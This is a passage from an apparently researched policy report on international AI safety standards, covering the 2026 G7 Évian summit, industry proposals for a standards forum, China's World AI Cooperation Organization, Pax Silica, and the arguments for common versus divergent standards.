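The idea that the institutes would coordinate all these efforts has held up least well. They have no joint seat in SC 42, and foreign ministries and heads of government run the newer groupings, with little sign that the institutes have a say. Individual members can still link the efforts. Singapore, for instance, belongs to the network and also brought the proposal on testing generative AI to SC 42.

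### The G7 at Évian

G7 leaders met in Évian, France, from 15 to 17 June 2026. *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7* (Bitter, 2026) quotes them as agreeing to "common standards in assessments methodologies of artificial intelligence models and algorithmic systems" and to share data and impartial evaluations. The language on standards is more specific than in any of the AI summit declarations because it identifies what the standards should cover. But the passage doesn't specify who will write them or by when.

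The G7 already had a code of conduct and a reporting framework, the Hiroshima AI Process, and had updated the framework only a month earlier. Tanner and colleagues note that the leaders' texts did not mention it. The new promise of common standards would be more convincing if the leaders had explained what they wanted to do with the Hiroshima process.

Press reports differ on how much the G7 leaders agreed on. iTnews' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* describes a joint statement that assigns finance officials, regulators and cyber experts to assess frontier models' effects on the economy. Newswav's *G7 leaders seek common ground on AI access and safeguards* reports that the leaders discussed access to advanced AI but did not agree on a joint declaration. Both may be right if the leaders agreed to study the models but not on who should have access to them. President Emmanuel Macron said that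 several democratic powers would start work in the coming months on a platform for common AI standards.

#### The executives' proposal

On the last day, the leaders had lunch with about a dozen technology executives, some of whom proposed different versions of a new international body. The Next Web's *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman wanted a forum that "establishes globally accepted standards for testing", analyses capabilities and risks impartially, and gives countries a place to cooperate. Anthropic's Dario Amodei and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis called for a US-led coalition. Amodei's version included shared access to frontier models and a chip trade that excludes China.

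Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, compared the proposed forum to the Financial Stability Board, according to Semafor's *AI CEOs pitch G7 leaders on global standards forum for advanced models* (2026). The G20 created that board after the 2008 financial crisis, and Carney used to chair it. It coordinates national regulators and makes non-binding recommendations. China is also a member, so a forum modeled closely on the board would be quite different from the coalition Amodei described.

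Most of these details come from OpenAI staff or unnamed sources, who may have thought the participants agreed more than they did. The lunch produced no binding commitments.

#### Should the G7 accept?

Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, thinks the G7 should accept the AI standards offer if governments and civil society take part alongside the companies and somebody enforces the result. In Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026), he accepts that companies have a legitimate complaint about conflicting national rules. But he warns that a forum limited to technical questions would solve the companies' problem while letting governments merely appear to act.

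Wheeler offers two precedents from finance. The G7 set up the Financial Action Task Force in 1989 to write standards against money laundering, and countries that don't comply risk being blacklisted. The Basel Committee writes standards for how much capital banks must hold, which national regulators enforce. (He credits the G7 with creating the committee after 2008, but central banks had set it up in the 1970s. The rules he has in mind, Basel III, do date from after the crisis.)

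The precedents support his main point, that a standard can become compulsory in practice without a treaty. They work partly because banks need to do business with one another, so exclusion harms them. Frontier AI might offer similar leverage, since many firms and governments want access to the best models. But banking regulators already existed in 1989, whereas few countries now have a regulator that could check a frontier model.

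Wheeler is also more concerned with competition than with catastrophic risk. The "behavioral standards" he wants would cover, for example, whether developers open their models and computing power to other businesses and whether auditors review their conduct. Someone who worries mainly about biological weapons could support his two conditions and still want the standards to cover different subjects.

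#### Who would own the standards?

The most serious objection is that whoever controls the standards gains power over everyone who depends on the technology. The US government illustrated this risk on 12 June, three days before the summit, when it restricted two of Anthropic's most advanced models on national security grounds. To comply, Anthropic disabled both models worldwide until 1 July. Newsday reported concern that such decisions could leave Europe, Canada and others in an "extremely vulnerable position".

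A US-led standards body could make this worse. Chris Lehane of OpenAI told reporters that the standards might be a "pathway" to continued access to frontier models. If so, a country would have to meet the standards to get the models, and the US would have a large say in whether it had met them. If the body required partner countries to keep Chinese chips out of their data centres, for example, a government in south-east Asia could lose its hospitals' AI system over a rule unrelated to the system's safety.

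Bitter writes that, in response, the other G7 members want to cooperate with the United States while becoming less dependent on it, and are spending heavily on their own computing and AI companies. This is a reasonable hedge, but it takes years, and until then they would be negotiating standards with the country that supplies the models.

The objection is weaker against ISO. Americans hold the chair and the secretariat of SC 42, but each national body has one vote, and the United States can't expel anybody. WTO members have also agreed that bodies that write international standards should be open to all members, so a club of democracies would struggle to give its texts the same status in trade law as ISO's.

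A smaller group may still be justified for some of the work. The United States is unlikely to share details of its weapons tests with China or Russia in any forum, and they probably wouldn't share theirs either.

### China's organisation and Pax Silica

In July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization. China had proposed the organization a year earlier to share AI more widely and to coordinate countries' development plans, rules and technical standards. Chinese officials present it as open to all, in contrast to exclusive Western clubs. Participants in the discussion that Tanner and colleagues record noted that the agreement had no Western signatories and few African ones, and regarded it as more of an "optics exercise" than a source of clear commitments.

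It is awkward for an organisation that promises to help the developing world to have so few African signatories. Some of the same participants thought China had done more for poorer countries by releasing models that anyone can download. These releases may also spread Chinese technical practices faster than a treaty would, since a developer who builds on a Chinese model is likely to use the tests and tools that come with it.

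At ITU's summit in July, a Chinese government research institute launched an initiative that asks organisations worldwide to pool their benchmarks and evaluation capacity. As described, the initiative is close to what Altman proposed in Évian three weeks earlier, though it has a different host.

Pax Silica is an American initiative to secure the supply of chips, AI and critical minerals. The State Department launched it in December 2025 with a non-binding declaration, and it had 24 signatories by the end of June, including the EU. It has no published programme on AI safety standards. Its nearest equivalent is a planned system of credentials that would show where a shipment of chips or minerals came from and speed it through customs, starting with a trial in Panama. The partners will need to agree on what counts as a valid credential, which may lead to a common standard for moving chips, but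 that standard would not cover the models that run on them.

Participants in the same discussion also questioned what Pax Silica offers its members. Many signatories seem to want reassurance that they will keep access to American models, which a non-binding declaration can't give them.

| Group | Members | United States | China | Work on AI standards so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SC 42 | 75 national bodies | In | In | 40 published documents |
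| Network of institutes | 9 countries and the EU | In | Out | Joint tests and a first guide |
| Forum proposed in Évian | Democratic countries, with AI firms | Would lead | Out, in most versions | None |
| Pax Silica | 24 signatories | Leads | Out | A planned system of credentials for shipments |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | 29 signatories | Out | Leads | None yet |

SC 42 is the only group in the table that includes both the United States and China, and it has published by far the most standards. Heads of government give it much less attention than they give the others, which may be part of the reason it still works.

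### One set of standards or several?

#### The case for one set

The simplest argument for shared standards is cost. Suppose six countries each require their own $200,000 evaluation of an AI tool for reading X-rays. A start-up that sells the tool in all six pays $1.2 million, but would pay only $200,000 if they all accepted the same evaluation. A frontier developer would hardly notice the difference, so divergent standards mostly hurt small firms and patients in small countries where the tool isn't worth selling.

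Common standards also make trade easier and disputes less likely. A country that writes its own test can favor local products, deliberately or not, which is harder to do with a test that 40 other countries use.

The third argument is about safety. A model released in one country can reach the rest of the world within hours, especially if anyone can download it. If nine countries require a safeguard and a tenth doesn't, a developer can release the model in the tenth, so the country with the weakest rules limits how safe everyone is.

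This is the strongest reason for a common set, but it requires much more than the other two. Countries can save money and ease trade just by measuring in the same way, but to remove the weakest jurisdiction they need the same limit, and every country with a capable developer has to enforce it. None of the groups in the table can make that happen, and a voluntary standard would not solve the problem if the tenth country ignored it.

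#### The case for several

Critics of a single set of standards argue first that it would be too slow. ISO allows up to 36 months for a project, or longer with an extension. The UN's scientific panel reported that the length of the tasks AI agents can complete doubles every seven months, at the slower of its rates. If that rate holds, agents will handle tasks about 35 times as long at the end of a 36-month project as at the start. But small groups aren't always faster. The network of institutes, with only ten members, needed more than a year and a half to finish its first guide.

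Values also differ between countries. This matters for standards, which Seizo Onoe, head of ITU's standards bureau, described in ISO's announcement of the Seoul Statement as tools to uphold "the principles we want to live by". ITU reports that formal standards procedures struggle with questions like fairness because legal systems define fairness differently. In American employment law, for instance, officials often suspect discrimination if one group's selection rate is less than four fifths of another's, while EU law has no single figure. A world standard for hiring tools would have to pick one approach or be vague.

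This argument is convincing for hiring, policing and speech. It is much weaker for biological weapons, because nearly every state has already renounced them by treaty and cultural differences give no country a reason to allow chatbots that help people make pathogens.

Industry capture is a risk with any standard, since company employees do much of the drafting. If there is only one committee, companies that dominate it can shape the rules everywhere. Having several committees may be worse, because a large developer can send people to five of them, while a consumer group with two staff might manage one. Paying for public-interest experts to attend is a better remedy, however many committees there are.

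The best argument for having several sets of standards is that testing methods are still poor. In the invented case of the developer near a biological-weapons threshold, the early test understated the danger. If a global standard had prescribed that test, every developer would have made the same mistake, and it would have been harder to notice because nobody would have had a second method to compare it with.

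#### What could be common now?

The arguments support different answers for different parts of a standard. Countries could agree quite soon on how to report a test. Reports would state which version of the model the evaluators used, how many attempts it had, what tools it could use and whether they switched off its refusals. These details would have prevented the confusion between the 20 and 89 percent figures in the example above. Evaluators would still be free to choose their own tests, and readers could compare rival methods fairly. The network's guide already covers much of this, and SC 42 could turn it into an international standard through the project that Singapore has proposed.

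Common limits are worth pursuing for a few severe dangers, where the risk crosses borders and countries' values differ least. For fairness and most other everyday harms, national limits with comparable tests are probably enough.

Standards for AI agents will be an early test of whether the United States and China can agree even on methods. The American government has announced its own initiative on agent standards, and participants in the discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise thought the two countries might split. Some firms already combine American and Chinese models, so a split would be expensive for them. A Brazilian company whose agent used both, for example, might have to test it against two definitions of safety and explain to customers why it met only one.
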